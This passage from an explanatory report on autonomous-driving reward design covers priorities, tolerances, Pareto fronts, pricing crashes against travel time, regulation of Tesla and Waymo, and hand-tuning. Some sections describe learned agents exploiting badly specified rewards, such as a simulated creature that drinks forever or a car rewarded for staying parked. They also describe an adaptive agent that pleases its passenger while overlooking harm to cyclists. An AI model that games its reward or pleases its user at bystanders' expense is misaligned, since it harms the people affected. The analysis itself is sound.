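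The order of the rules can greatly change what the car does. In another test, vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, in both its own lane and the opposite one, and the car couldn't stop in time. When all collisions had the same priority, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault had higher priority, it stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed.

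The company's code had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Engineers can still combine rules of equal rank in a weighted sum.

### Strict ordering and standing still

In a strict, or lexicographic, ordering, every rule ranks above or below every other. The second rule matters only when two options tie on the first, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. Exact ties are rare when the top rule measures a quantity such as distance, so that rule decides almost every choice.

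If clearance ranks above progress, a car will stand still when that leaves a clearance of 2.00 metres and driving on would leave 1.99 metres. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns about this kind of behaviour and adds that a learned policy's predictions are noisy, so the one-centimetre difference may not be real.

One solution is to count clearance only below a threshold, as Censi and colleagues do. If the threshold is 1 metre, both options get a perfect clearance score, so the one that makes more progress wins. Another solution is to set a tolerance and treat differences within it as ties. In the four-policy example, ranking safety first selects A. With a tolerance of 0.05, B ties with A on safety and wins on efficiency. With a tolerance of 0.20, C also ties on safety and wins on efficiency. A limit of 0.75 gives the same result, because a tolerance is a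 limit measured from the safest available option.

### Five ranked objectives in simulated traffic

Abouelazm and colleagues built a ranking with tolerances into reinforcement learning. They rank five objectives:

1. Safety: no collisions and no leaving the road
2. Risk: keeping clear of other road users
3. Lane keeping
4. Progress
5. Comfort

The network predicts a range of possible returns for each action on each objective. To compare actions on one objective, the program scales these predictions and then builds an ideal set of outcomes by taking the best prediction at each point in the range, from the worst outcomes to the best. An action beats another if it is closer to this ideal by more than the tolerance.

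Suppose braking has a scaled safety return of −0.2 in bad outcomes and 0 in good ones, while pulling out has −1.0 and 0.1. The ideal takes the better return in each case, −0.2 and 0.1. On average, braking falls short of it by 0.05 and pulling out by 0.40, a difference of 0.35. If the tolerance is 0.2, the car brakes, however much progress it would make by pulling out. If the tolerance is 0.4, the two actions count as equally safe, and the car uses the lower-ranked objectives to choose between them.

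If all the predictions for an objective share one scale, the method compares only average returns and doesn't use the rest of the distribution. No action can beat the ideal at any point, so an action's average distance from the ideal is the ideal's average minus the action's average. The ideal's average cancels out when the program subtracts one such distance from another.

The program compares actions on one objective at a time, from highest priority to lowest, and removes those that lose each comparison. A lower objective can't restore an action that a higher one has ruled out. The car picks at random from the actions that remain. Training uses the same ranking, so the network's predictions of progress don't include gains from actions that the safety comparison would rule out.

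Abouelazm and colleagues trained the policy on intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, then tested it on three intersections it hadn't seen. They compared it with a similar learner that used a weighted sum of the same reward terms. They trained each method with three seeds.

| Traffic density | Success, weighted / ranked | Collisions, weighted / ranked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% / 82% | 25% / 18% |
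| 0.75 | 51% / 68% | 47% / 31% |
| 1.0 | 43% / 64% | 54% / 35% |

In the densest traffic, the ranked policy also completed more of its route, averaging 69 percent compared with 56 percent for the weighted policy, so it did better on both safety and progress. A larger network doesn't explain the gain, because a weighted-sum version with five sets of outputs succeeded in only 50 percent of runs.

But the experiment tested the weighted sum with only one set of weights, taken from the team's 2025 paper, so it can't show that ranking beats a well-tuned weighted sum. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the experiment used only three seeds and the weighted policy's success rate in dense traffic had a standard deviation of 18 points.

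The tolerance mattered about as much as the ranking. The results in the table use a tolerance of 0.2. At 0.4, the ranked policy succeeded in 46 percent of runs in dense traffic and crashed in 51 percent, hardly better than the weighted sum.

### Limits and tolerances are numbers too

Someone still has to choose the limit, the tolerance or the clearance threshold. These numbers can need as much tuning as weights do. For one version of their barrier rule, Li and colleagues tried a grid of values for two settings and kept the pair that led to the fewest violations.

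A limit also implies a rate of trade-off between efficiency and safety. If the company in the four-policy example may alternate between policies, raising the required average safety from 0.75 to 0.76 lowers the best possible efficiency from 0.7875 to 0.775. That is a loss of 1.25 points of efficiency per point of safety, and the multiplier settles around this value. A company that keeps the limit at 0.75 has decided that another point of safety isn't worth 1.25 points of efficiency.

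Once a policy meets the safety limit, further safety gives it no advantage. A policy with a safety of 0.76 and an efficiency of 0.67 would rank above C, which has 0.80 and 0.66, although few people would give up 0.04 of safety to gain 0.01 of efficiency. Tolerances have the same flaw. A team can reduce the problem by keeping a safety weight as well as the limit.

Limits have practical advantages. People can discuss a limit of one crash per 500,000 km without knowing the reward formula. The limit also keeps its meaning when engineers add a comfort term or change the units of progress, whereas a weight may need retuning.

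### When each approach suits

Jia and How's comparison of weights and priorities is the fairest, because they tuned the weighted sum first. Their simulated delivery robot had to avoid steps it couldn't climb and, as a lower priority, keep off lawns. They tried 12 settings of the weighted sum on seven trips, then tested the best three on all 60.

| Average per 60 trips | Weighted sum, best three settings | Ranked objectives |
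|---|---|---|
| Successful trips | 50 to 51 | 56 |
| Failures at a step | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| Metres on lawn per trip | 6.3 to 6.8 | 2.6 |
| Metres driven per trip | 27 to 28 | 37 |

The ranked version did better on both priorities, but its routes were about a third longer. Jia and How explain that a long trip can build up much more lawn cost than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in order on one trip may fail on another. Scaling each term to between 0 and 1 at every step wouldn't solve this, because the totals would still grow with trip length.

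On short robot-arm tasks, where costs varied less, a tuned weighted sum did about as well as ranking but was harder to tune. In one obstacle test, the weighted sum achieved full success only at a weight of 1, while the ranked method did so at any setting of its main parameter from 0.1 to 1,000.

Weights therefore suit objectives people are willing to trade against each other, such as comfort, energy and travel time, especially when trips are similar. Priorities are more useful when penalties vary widely between trips or when every option breaks some rule, as long as small differences count as ties. A limit suits a requirement the team can state as a rate and measure often enough during training. A fixed rule applied at every step may be enough for a danger the car can almost always avoid, such as moving into an occupied lane.

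One car can use several of these methods. The truck policy described earlier combines adjustable weights with a fixed filter on lane changes. A team could add a limit on near misses, vary that limit instead of the safety weight, and plot trip time for each value.

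## Choosing a point on the trade-off and who chooses it

A Pareto front shows how much longer trips take for each gain in safety, but not whether the gain is worth the extra time. Picking the operating point, the policy the car will use, requires someone to judge, explicitly or not, how bad a crash is compared with a delay. Two people who agree on every number in the plot can judge this differently and choose different policies.

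Suppose a team has five policies left after retesting (the numbers are invented):

| Policy | Crashes per 100,000 trips | Minutes per trip | Extra minutes per crash avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 14 | |
| Q | 6 | 15 | 25,000 |
| R | 3 | 17 | 67,000 |
| S | 2 | 20 | 300,000 |
| T | 1.5 | 23 | 600,000 |

The last column compares each policy with the one above it. Going from P to Q adds a minute to each of 100,000 trips and avoids four crashes, which works out to 25,000 minutes of extra travel per crash avoided.

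### The bend in the front

Many engineers would pick R by eye, because beyond R each avoided crash requires giving up more than four times as much efficiency as before. An engineer can also find such a bend by formula, rescaling both columns so that the best value is 0 and the worst is 1, adding the two values for each policy, and choosing the policy with the lowest sum. R scores 0.18 + 0.33 = 0.51, lower than Q at 0.64 and S at 0.73.

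The rescaling implicitly sets how many minutes of travel time count as much as one crash, although the method's appeal is that nobody has to choose that number. It treats the full range of trip times, 9 minutes, as equal to the full range of crash rates, 8.5 crashes per 100,000 trips, so one crash counts as much as about 106,000 minutes of travel time.

That exchange rate between minutes and crashes depends on which policies are in the table. Adding a reckless policy U that nobody would ever use, with 30 crashes and 13 minutes, lowers the rate to 35,000 minutes per crash and moves the bend from R to Q, which has twice as many crashes as R.

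Some fronts have no bend. In the earlier example of following distance, a gap of g seconds gave a risk of 1/g and a delay of g. The curve has a slope of −1 at a gap of one second, which looks like a bend on a square plot. If the engineer measures delay in quarter-seconds instead, the apparent bend moves to a gap of half a second, where the slope is now −1.

A bend in the trade-off curve is a good guide when it is so sharp that almost any sensible weight on crashes leads to the same policy. Here R is the best choice at any weight between 67,000 and 300,000 minutes per crash, which is a wide range but not wide enough to settle which policy to choose.

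### The price of a crash in minutes

The team can instead state openly how much travel time it would trade to avoid a crash, and compare that with official values. In the earlier example, the average crash cost $80,000, mostly from the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation recommends valuing time spent on local personal trips at half the median household's hourly income, which is about $20 an hour at recent incomes. Avoiding a crash is then worth 4,000 hours, or 240,000 minutes, of travel time. At that rate, the moves to Q and R are worth making, but the move to S isn't.

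This is easier to defend than choosing a bend in the front, but it relies heavily on the share of crashes that kill someone, which the front doesn't show. The $80,000 figure is based on one crash in 200 being fatal. If one in 100 is fatal, a crash is worth 453,000 minutes and S becomes the best policy. At one in 50, the best policy is T. A team that counts all crashes alike in simulation may have little idea which of these rates is right. Slower policies also probably have milder crashes, so it is wrong to use a single price per crash for all five policies.

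The crash rates are uncertain too. By the formula in the section on testing, telling policies S and T apart by their crash rates would take about 11 million trips with each.

Using the value of a statistical life to set the weights also involves the moral assumption that the price people put on risks to themselves can be applied to risks they impose on others. For example, a passenger who gets home three minutes earlier may be putting a cyclist in more danger.

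### Whose time and whose risk

The official price adds up everyone's gains and losses. The people involved each see only part of that sum. Suppose that passengers suffer a quarter of the harm in an average crash, and that the operator pays $25,000 per crash in claims and earns 50 cents for each minute a car is free to take fares:

| Point of view | Price of a crash in minutes | Preferred policy |
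|---|---|---|
| Everyone together, at official values | 240,000 | R |
| Passenger | 60,000 | Q |
| Operator | 50,000 | Q |
| Pedestrian who never rides | No upper limit | T |

Passengers and operators agree here, and they are the ones whose wishes reach the engineers first. Pedestrians get none of the time saved. (Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, which softens the conflict without removing it.)

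A real reward function can be much further from the official price than this. The reward function for the truck policy described earlier had a crash penalty of 1,000 euros and a driver cost of 50 euros an hour. With equal weights, one crash counts as much as 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, of the driver's time. At that rate, even U would be the best policy in the table.

Regulators can change the operator's choice without editing the reward function. If each crash also carries an expected cost of $50,000 from fines or a suspended permit, the operator will accept up to 150,000 minutes of added travel time to avoid one crash, and it prefers R. But regulators may lean towards more caution than passengers and pedestrians together would want, because the public is likely to blame them for a death they could have prevented, while a few minutes added to every trip rarely makes the news.

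### Fitting weights to people's comparisons

Another way to get a price is to show people pairs of drives, ask which they prefer, and find the weights that best predict their answers. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability of preferring drive 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the two drives. Suppose 73 percent of people prefer a drive that is two minutes shorter and otherwise the same. The formula gives 73 percent when the rewards differ by 1, so each minute saved adds 0.5 to the reward. If people split evenly when the shorter drive also includes one extra hard braking, the braking lowers the reward by 1, as much as two extra minutes would.

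The model assumes that everyone scores drives by the same formula, with only chance variation in their answers, and that people can see how drives differ. But Q and R differ by one crash in about 33,000 trips, so they look alike in any clip a person would be willing to watch. Researchers who want opinions on crashes have to describe a crash and ask about it.

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 scenarios in which a car can't stop in time and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. People picked the more ethical outcome from each pair they were shown. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict these choices and used its output as part of the reward for training a policy. They set the reward weights by hand, at 0.7 for the network's output and 0.3 for a basic safety term.

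Mbrice and colleagues then checked the policy against a written rule to minimise casualties among pedestrians. It followed the rule in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). In about half the scenarios, it chose self-sacrifice instead of the option with the fewest casualties. When they trained the policy without human feedback, it matched the rule much more often. They conclude that training on human feedback teaches ethics "as humans live it".

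The paper acknowledges that the humans were two people from a college population, and the result may not describe even those two well. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 scenarios, so a policy that always swerved left would have matched the rule more often than the trained one did. The reward network was also overfitting, or memorising its few examples, so Mbrice and colleagues had to update it less often. A bad fit and a real preference for self-sacrifice would both lower the score, and 40 test scenarios can't distinguish between them.

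### Averaging people who disagree

A pooled reward model averages its raters' preferences. If one rater always prefers to swerve and the other always prefers to stay on course, the model gives both actions the same score, which matches neither rater's preference.

With more people, the choice depends on which quantity the team averages. Suppose seven people out of ten think a crash is worth 40,000 minutes of travel and three think it is worth 700,000. The average is 238,000 minutes, which selects R. But the team could just as easily write the same opinions as crashes per minute, average those and convert back, which gives 56,000 minutes and selects Q.

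It seems safer to ask how satisfied each person would be with each policy and average the answers. Suppose seven riders and three cyclists score three of the policies from 0 to 1:

| Policy | Each rider | Each cyclist | Plain average | Extra weight on the worst off | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| T | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.42 |

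The plain average selects Q, which the cyclists strongly dislike. It selects Q whenever riders make up more than two thirds of the panel, so a company that surveys mostly its own customers largely determines the result by its choice of panel.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the rules in the last two columns as alternatives to an average, which may overlook minority views. The generalised Gini function sorts people from least to most satisfied and gives the least satisfied more weight. In the table, the three worst-off people count double. Nash welfare multiplies all ten scores and takes the tenth root. Both rules select R.

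Neither rule is neutral, because somebody has to decide how much extra weight the worst off get. Nash welfare prevents a person from gaining influence by multiplying all their scores by ten, but a single score of zero makes the whole result zero, so any one person can effectively veto an option.

Vamplew and colleagues also suggest computing the whole front and letting the people affected choose from it by consultation or vote. They warn that this is slow and that every voting system has known flaws. Most learning methods can handle only two to four objectives, so training with one objective per person soon becomes impractical. That limit matters less once the front is computed, because scoring five policies for thousands of people takes only simple arithmetic.

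A plain average across the panel is fair only if the panel resembles the people who bear the risk, and even then it can leave a minority badly off. The problem is worse in a car that adapts to its user's reactions. Vamplew and colleagues describe an AI agent that apologises when its user seems displeased and switches to another policy on the Pareto front. In a car, such an agent would detect a passenger's impatience but not that its driving had frightened a cyclist.

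### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla leaves part of the choice to the driver. Its US manual page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists five speed profiles for the driver-assistance system. Sloth, the default, stays under the speed limit. Chill keeps to slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, and Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often. Mad Max drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still. When The Driven tried the June 2026 version in Australia, it found every profile except Mad Max.

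The profiles look like the adjustable policies described earlier, but Tesla's page describes only behaviour and gives no weights. According to the release notes copied in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a more assertive profile has a higher maximum speed. That difference could come from a plain speed cap, a weight, a separately trained policy or a mixture of these.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. The investigation covered about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Shepardson (2025) reported in *US agency acts over reports of Tesla 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* that NHTSA asked Tesla about the mode later that month, after drivers posted reports of speeding. The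 agency said in a statement quoted by Carrier Management (2025) that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", which implies that a driver who selects Mad Max is responsible for how the car drives.

The investigation may not show whether the faster profiles are more dangerous. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent to Tesla in December, cites 62 complaints about problems such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. NHTSA requested 33 details on each incident, including the software version and the speed at the first warning, but not the selected profile. The vehicle logs it also requested might record the profile. To compare profiles, the agency would also need the distance driven in each one, which it didn't request.

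Tesla's own robotaxis have no driver to hold responsible. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and reports no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

### A speed limit set by regulators

European authorities approve a system before it goes on sale, whereas in the US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system for the Netherlands after more than a year and a half of tests, and warns that the European and American versions are not comparable.

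The Dutch edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* manual page describes a speed offset instead of named profiles. The offset is a percentage by which the car may exceed the detected limit. A second setting lets the car adjust its maximum speed to its surroundings. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says this setting lets the car follow other traffic when the detected limit is uncertain, which departs from current law.

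Both settings drew objections. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority recommended voting against EU-wide approval unless Tesla made changes. *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, called for the rejection of two speed functions.

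In November 2026, RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the largest offset above the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). In a 50 km/h zone, that lowers the highest permitted speed from 75 km/h to 55 km/h, which reduces the car's maximum kinetic energy by 46 percent. EU countries may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

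The regulators and their critics didn't need to know any of the reward weights to argue about this trade-off between speed and safety, because they were arguing about a speed, which anyone can check with a speedometer.

### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has said that it wanted its cars to drive more assertively. In SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), David Margines, a director of product management, says that engineers tested more human-like behaviour to get people to their destinations faster. He argues that assertive cars are more predictable and, according to Waymo's data, safer. SFist notes that it hasn't seen the data.

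Later that year his colleague Chris Ludwick used the phrase "confidently assertive" in The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). He said Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. The same article describes a pedestrian in a crosswalk who was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. His surprise counts against the claim that assertive cars are more predictable, at least for pedestrians used to the old style.

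If Margines is right, the earlier policy was dominated and the change improved both safety and speed. This is possible because a car that hesitates can confuse the drivers behind it. If he is wrong, Waymo moved along the front and accepted more risk for shorter trips. The public statements don't show which happened. They also don't mention weights, and Waymo could have changed the cars' driving with new training data, a new planner or different rules. In NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the host attributes illegal U-turns and abrupt lane changes to the new programming. Waymo could have wanted assertive cars without wanting illegal U-turns, some of which could be ordinary errors.

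Waymo does publish crash counts, next to the number expected from human drivers. A copy from March 2026 gives these figures for crashes with a reported injury:

| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 66 | 5 | −92% |
| With a cyclist | 46 | 7 | −85% |
| With a motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | −81% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 262 | 10 | −96% |
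| Between vehicles, front to rear | 102 | 57 | −44% |

The breakdown shows that people outside the car benefit too, and it is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do. But it provides little evidence about the effect of the change in driving style, because the counts cover driving both before and after it. If a new style raised the injury rate by 20 percent over the last fifth of the distance, the total would rise by only 4 percent, which could easily be due to chance with counts this small.

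### The freeway bar

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways despite their low crash counts. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, despite earlier restrictions and fixes after similar incidents. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were blocking traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company also restricted its freeway driving in other markets while it reviewed its performance.

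The public record doesn't support linking these incidents to the more assertive style. A car that fails to recognise a closed lane will drive into it at any safety weight. The DMV's conditions for lifting the bar suggest that detection is at least part of the problem, since Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect construction zones and emergency vehicles as well as respond to them.

The bar does show that a regulator may count outcomes missing from the company's chart. A Pareto front of injury crashes against trip time would not record that a car drove among road workers if it hit none of them.

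### What the companies disclose

Neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes the reward weights its cars use, or the set of policies it chose from. Outsiders can't tell whether, or how much, reward weights determine how the cars drive. Tesla describes each of its driving profiles in a sentence, and Waymo states a general aim and publishes its crash counts.

Disclosure of outcomes is also disputed. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that Tesla asked for the safety file behind its European approval to stay sealed. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA based on a Reuters investigation, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused the company of promoting its system with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

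The public would learn much more about the choice from crash rates, speeding and trip times for each profile or major software version than from the reward weights, because a weight means little without the units and frequency of its term. Publishing those figures would also give away less of the design.

### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and lets companies choose how to meet it. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer overall than they would be without these vehicles.

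The first aim is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose human drivers average 8 crashes per 100,000 trips, and careful drivers make 80 percent of the trips but have only half the crashes, so their rate is 5 per 100,000. Policy Q, with a rate of 6, is safer than the average driver but fails the standard, while R, S and T meet it. Q could even make the roads more dangerous if most of the people who switched to it had been careful drivers.

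The standard therefore sets a limit, and the company still chooses among the policies that meet it. Which policies meet it also depends on how officials estimate the careful driver's crash rate, since nobody keeps crash statistics for careful and competent drivers as a group. For example, Q would meet the standard if the benchmark were 7.

The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences. A self-driving car that routinely broke the speed limit to keep up with traffic would have trouble meeting that requirement, even if its crash record were good.

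## When hand-tuned weights are good enough

Many teams tune the weights by hand instead of plotting a Pareto front and choosing from it. An engineer tries some weights, watches the car drive, and adjusts them until the driving looks right. When there are few weights and trials are quick, this can come very close to the best available settings. It can also produce a reward function that works only with one learning algorithm, or only on the roads where the engineer tuned it.

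### How engineers tune by hand

The eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues all worked in much the same way. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy with it, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the policy. This approach is common outside driving too. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated methods, notes that researchers jokingly call the process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network.

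Knox and colleagues object that a reward function should describe what people want from a drive, which doesn't change because one algorithm has trouble learning it. They accept trial and error in two cases. An engineer may tune hints freely, as long as they are kept separate from the outcome terms. An engineer may also change an outcome term after learning something about the task itself, for example after seeing the car stop across a crosswalk and realising that the reward function omits pedestrians. Halving the crash penalty because the current policy never leaves the parking space fits neither case.

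Trial and error catches some faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they reviewed, and think this may be because the designers had tuned away any they noticed.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward function that works well with one learner also works well with another. They used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. A simulated creature has 200 steps, can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and gets thirsty again at random. Its true score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward function has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

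Researchers trained a simple learner with 5,196 settings of the reward weights and ranked the settings by true score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the settings again, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions written by experts, and the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. With one of these reward functions, a simulated creature averaged about 28 fed steps per run under one algorithm and 3 under another.

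A driving team that tunes its weights with one algorithm and then switches to another can therefore lose most of what it gained. Even a longer final training run may cause problems. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually tune with short runs and then train the final policy for longer, so they choose the weights under different conditions from those of the final run.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task, and each expert tried about four reward functions. Of the 22 whose choices allowed the comparison, 15 had discarded a reward function that did clearly better than their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms. Counting this as overfitting is lenient, because the discarded function may have done worse under the algorithm the expert was using. Such overfitting matters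 mainly to a team that expects to change algorithms.

More worryingly, only 47 percent of the experts' final reward functions led to the right behavior when food and water were in opposite corners, compared with 83 percent when they were in neighbouring corners. More than half of the experts wrote a reward function that failed in some layouts, even though they had only four numbers to set and the grid had at most 36 squares.

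### Scoring moments instead of whole trips

Booth and colleagues trace many of these failures to how most of the experts (83 percent) set rewards, by ranking the four conditions from best to worst and giving each a number to match. One expert gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry and not thirsty, −0.35 for being fed and thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. The order looks sensible, but the best policy under this reward function is to stand at the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on every step, or 60 over a run, and never risks the −1. Only 30 percent of the experts mentioned that rewards add up over time.

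An engineer might reward a car with 0.1 points for every second it keeps a safe distance, but a car that stays parked for ten minutes would then earn 60 points. Engineers can catch this mistake without any training by adding up each reward term over a whole trip, including a trip on which the car never moves.

The study covers only one toy task, and an hour is much less time than an engineer would spend on a car. But real driving rewards have more terms and more ways to go wrong, so there is little reason to expect a lower failure rate.

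### When hand-tuning works well

Hand-tuning suits a problem with few weights. If an engineer tries three values for each weight that can vary, there are 9 combinations for two weights, 81 for four and 6,561 for eight. But some weights may hardly affect the result, and Stenger and colleagues suggest that this may have been true of some of the five weights in their planner.

Hand-tuning is also easier when a wide range of weights works well. In the four-policy example from the section on sweeps, policy B is best whenever the safety weight is between 1.25 and 4 times the efficiency weight. That range spans a factor of 3.2, so an engineer who keeps doubling or halving the ratio can't step over it. The improved version of policy C is best only over a range of about 8 percent, which such steps would usually miss.

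Hand-tuning depends most on quick trials. An engineer can try 50 settings of a planner in an afternoon if each takes a few minutes to run and watch. If the weights are for a learned policy that takes 22 hours to train, trying 50 settings takes 46 days on one machine.

### Feedback without a training run

One way to make trials quicker is to test the reward function on recorded behavior. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) measures how well a reward function agrees with an expert about which of two recorded runs is better. If there are no ties,

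TAC = (agreements − disagreements) / number of pairs

If 12 of the 15 pairs agree and 3 disagree, the coefficient is 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. The engineer can recalculate it immediately after every change to the weights.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du et al., 2026) tested whether seeing the coefficient helps people tune reward weights. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. All eleven could watch 15 pairs of clips, knew which clip in each pair the expert preferred, and saw how much reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient.

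| | With the coefficient | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Landings on the pad, after training | 63% | 20% |
| Weight adjustments per person | 44 | 50 |

The group with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload. The difference in landings is large but uncertain, with a one-sided p-value of 0.042 and standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. Still, many adjustments don't guarantee a good result. Five practitioners with advanced degrees made 50 adjustments each, and the craft landed on the pad a fifth of the time under their final reward functions.

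A driving team could use the same method by having an expert compare pairs of recorded drives. Fifteen pairs may be too few to predict what a trained policy will do. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, a similar coefficient predicted which trained racing policy a judge would prefer, but it did clearly better than chance only with about 100 comparisons. The method also can't set the crash penalty unless some recorded drives include crashes.

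Muslimani and colleagues point out that tuning took a lot of work even with the coefficient. They then trained reward models directly on people's comparisons, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 these models captured distinct driving styles.

### When changing the weights is enough

The Gran Turismo study also tested whether a poor reward function needs new terms or only new weights. A language model had written the reward functions, and their quality varied a lot between searches. The researchers used the best one as a reference and took the final reward functions from two searches that had gone badly. They kept the terms and adjusted only the weights until the rewards matched the reference almost perfectly on recorded laps, then trained new policies.

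With the first reward function, the new weights improved performance. With the second, the car finished in better positions but collided more often than expected from the match with the reference. This may be because two reward functions can give similar scores to ordinary racing but different scores to situations that are rare in the recorded laps, and a newly trained policy may get into those situations often. Two cases can't show how often new weights are enough, but the second is a reason not to judge a reward function only by recorded driving.

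The study also shows how much training it can take to improve on a carefully hand-designed reward. GT Sophy, a racing program that has beaten top human players, uses a reward function that reinforcement learning experts and game designers refined over time. The automated search found a better one in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt trained 20 policies for two days each, a fifth of the usual time, for a total of about 40 days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. The ten attempts together took about 400 days, not counting the final training runs. This gives a team with a good hand-tuned reward and a small budget a reason to keep that reward.

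Starting weights can be surprisingly good if the designer first puts the reward terms on a similar scale. *Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to simulated mobile robots that have to avoid collisions, stay inside an area, collect data before it overflows and save energy. A language model estimated the typical size of each reward term and proposed five sets of weights to balance them. Two of the five were already on the Pareto front, one favoring prompt collection and the other low energy use. The other three didn't meet the requirements.

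In repeated tests, the language model averaged 0.4 further rounds of adjustment when it started from balanced weights and 1.2 when it didn't. Xie and colleagues then made the energy weight 500 times too large. The model took 5.2 rounds to correct this, testing five settings per round. It began with fivefold steps, increased them, then reduced them once data overflows became less frequent. An engineer who halved the weight each time would need nine steps to undo the error.

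These are averages over five repetitions of one task outside driving. They suggest that roughly balanced weights achieve most of what careful tuning would, and that a designer can quickly fix even a huge error in one weight if the test results show which weight is wrong. In driving, crashes are too rare to give such clear feedback.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six automated methods on simulated robot tasks and found that additional rounds of adjustment brought diminishing returns. The paper suggests this happened because most of the reward functions were weighted sums, and later rounds mainly changed the coefficients.

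### Expert settings compared with searched fronts

Three of the driving studies described earlier compared an expert's planner weights with weights found by a search. The expert's weights came close to the Pareto front in the studies by Gharib and colleagues and Zarrouki and colleagues, but performed much worse than the best setting in Bravo-Palacios and colleagues' racing study.

The driving tasks may explain part of this difference. Gharib and colleagues simulated an urban road at ordinary speeds and limited sideways acceleration to 0.3 g. Some of them worked at IAV, an engineering company, so the expert probably knew this kind of planner well. Bravo-Palacios and colleagues wanted the highest speed a car could hold without sliding, a task where a person has less experience to draw on. But Zarrouki and colleagues' expert also tuned for a racetrack and did well, so three studies aren't enough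 to show when experts fall short.

None of the three studies measured crashes. They compared speed, smoothness and how closely the car followed its path, all of which an engineer can see on a screen after one lap. An expert's success with these is weak evidence that they could find the best trade-off between trip time and the risk of a crash that happens once in thousands of trips.

### A stopping test

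A team can decide whether to stop tuning by going through five conditions in order:

1. The reward function passes the checks described in the section on objectives.
2. The car meets its safety limit even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error.
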